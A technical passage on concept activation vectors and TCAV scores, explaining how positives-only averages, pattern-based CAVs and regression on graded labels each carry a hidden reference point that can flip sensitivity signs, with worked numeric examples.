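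According to *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey of such methods (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), they did this to reduce the effect of the choice of random negatives. It removes that source of variation because there are no negatives to draw.

Averaging only the positives gives the same CAV as a difference of means in which every negative has zero activations. The hidden reference is therefore the origin, a point that any real text or image may not produce. In the three-activation example, the CAV is m+, (3, 4, 0), and the sensitivity is 3 − 4 = −1.

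The location of the origin depends partly on arbitrary choices in how the network is written. Suppose an engineer adds 2 to the first activation for every input and adjusts the constants in the next layer to cancel the change. The network's outputs and gradients stay the same, but the positives' mean is now (5, 4, 0), the sensitivity is 5 − 4 = 1, and the TCAV score goes from 0 to 1. The difference between the positives' mean and the negatives' mean would not change, because the added 2 appears in both.

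The null score also changes. If the analyst averages random photographs in the same way, the result is close to the pool's mean, (1, 0, 1), whose sensitivity is 3. Random sets would then nearly always score 1, which would be highly significant in a test against 0.5. Comparing the concept with these random averages solves this problem, but it makes the random pool the reference again.

Comparisons between two concepts are safer. The difference between the sensitivities to explicit and implicit abuse doesn't depend on the origin, as long as the analyst doesn't rescale the averages. Each concept's TCAV score still depends on the origin, because the score uses the sign of the sensitivity.

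### Pattern-based CAVs

Pahde and colleagues reverse the usual regression. Rather than predicting the concept label from the activations, they predict each activation from the label. The resulting pattern-based CAV is

h = cov(a, t) / var(t)

where a is an image's activation vector and t is its label. An equivalent calculation, up to scale, is to multiply (a − ā) by (t − t̄) for every image and add up the results, where ā and t̄ are the averages over the labelled sample. With yes-or-no labels, this is the difference of means. The hidden reference is therefore the rest of the labelled sample, and the images labelled "no" are its negatives.

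Pahde and colleagues show that a pattern-based CAV protects against false sensitivity caused by variation unrelated to the concept. In a two-dimensional example, they built a model that ignores the concept, so the sensitivity should be zero. They then added unrelated variation and rotated its direction. The pattern-based CAV gave a sensitivity of zero at every angle, while the sensitivity from a classifier's CAV changed with the angle.

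The unrelated variation had the same distribution in images with and without the concept, so it cancelled out in the difference of means. Changing the negatives usually changes their average. If the images without the concept had been darker, the pattern-based CAV would also have contained brightness.

Their test on computer-drawn birds has the same limitation. They designed each class to depend on one body part and randomised the others, whereas few collections of real photographs randomise everything except the concept. On the drawn birds, pattern-based CAVs gave TCAV scores as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks, while classifier CAVs did so only in the ResNet18.

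### Regression on graded labels

The formula for h also works when t is a number, such as the contrast of the stripes on a scale from 0 to 10, so no image is simply a positive or a negative. Pahde and colleagues tested only yes-or-no labels and left other kinds to future research.

Here the hidden reference is the sample mean. Each image's weight is its contrast minus the mean, t − t̄, so images with below-average contrast act as negatives. For example, four images with contrasts of 0, 1, 2 and 5 have a mean of 2 and weights of −2, −1, 0 and 3. If the analyst adds five images with a contrast of 8, the mean rises to 5.33, and the image with a contrast of 5 changes from the only positive to a weak negative.

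This doesn't necessarily change the direction. If every activation rises in a straight line with contrast, and nothing else in the images varies with contrast, h estimates the same vector for any sample that contains a range of contrasts. But suppose that each unit of contrast adds a vector s to the activations and each unit of brightness adds u. Then

h = s + [cov(brightness, contrast) / var(contrast)] × u

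If brightness rises by half a unit for each unit of contrast in the sample, h is s + 0.5u. In another sample, h might be s − 0.5u, and the sensitivity to contrast could have the opposite sign.

Graded labels help most when the analyst controls the images, for instance by printing the same pattern at several contrasts with the same average brightness. With photographs from the web, the analyst still needs to repeat the regression on different samples and compare the signs, just as they would with different pools of negatives.
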